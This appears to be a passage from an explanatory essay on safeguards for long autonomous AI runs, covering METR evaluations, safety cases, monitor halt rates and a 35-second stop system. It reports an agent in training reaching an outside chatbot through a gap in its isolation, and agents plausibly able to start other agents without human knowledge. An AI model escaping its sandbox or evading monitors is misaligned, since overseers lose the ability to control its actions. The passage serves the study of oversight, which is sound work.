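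In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, mainly on long, difficult tasks, to judge how much the model would speed up AI research. METR says in its summary that it did not try to assess the model's alignment, meaning whether the model pursues the goals its developers intend. A high score on these tasks is therefore not evidence that long runs are safe. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

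METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk more directly in a pilot study of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that such agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small group of agents running without human knowledge. This conclusion is about what could happen and includes no probability per run or per attempt.

### Safety cases and a halt within 35 seconds

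Developers have started to write down how they justify long autonomous runs. A *safety case* is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risk is acceptable, and other hazardous industries already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

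In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described its safeguards from training to public release. These safeguards fit Bouke's model fairly well. Alignment training is meant to lower the agent's disposition to overstep and make it more likely to stop. Isolation and blocking lower the environment's yield. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment alone. When employees begin using a model for real work, it gets access to the internet, internal messages and source code. This access raises the yield, so safety depends more on the agent's disposition.

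OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of the research environment. This test measures the yield, the part of the escape hazard that can't be learned from incident reports, without waiting for an agent to misbehave by itself. But it covers only the routes these models find, and the next model may find others.

A monitor changes the model's calculation only if it can end a run. Suppose that, in the first hazard example, a monitor ends 5% of the remaining runs at each attempt. The 1% run budget then allows 25 attempts instead of 12. If the monitor ends 6%, the budget allows any number of attempts. A monitor that stopped runs at random would have the same effect, but at 6% it would cut the share of runs that complete the task from 73% to 30%. False alarms therefore matter as much here as they did for E-valuator.

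Stopping also has to be quick. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, or if the system itself fails. Reaching that decision can take much longer. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes an incident on 20 September in which an agent in training reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its isolation. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the job stopped only after two and a half hours. An agent that takes one action a minute would take about 150 actions in that time.
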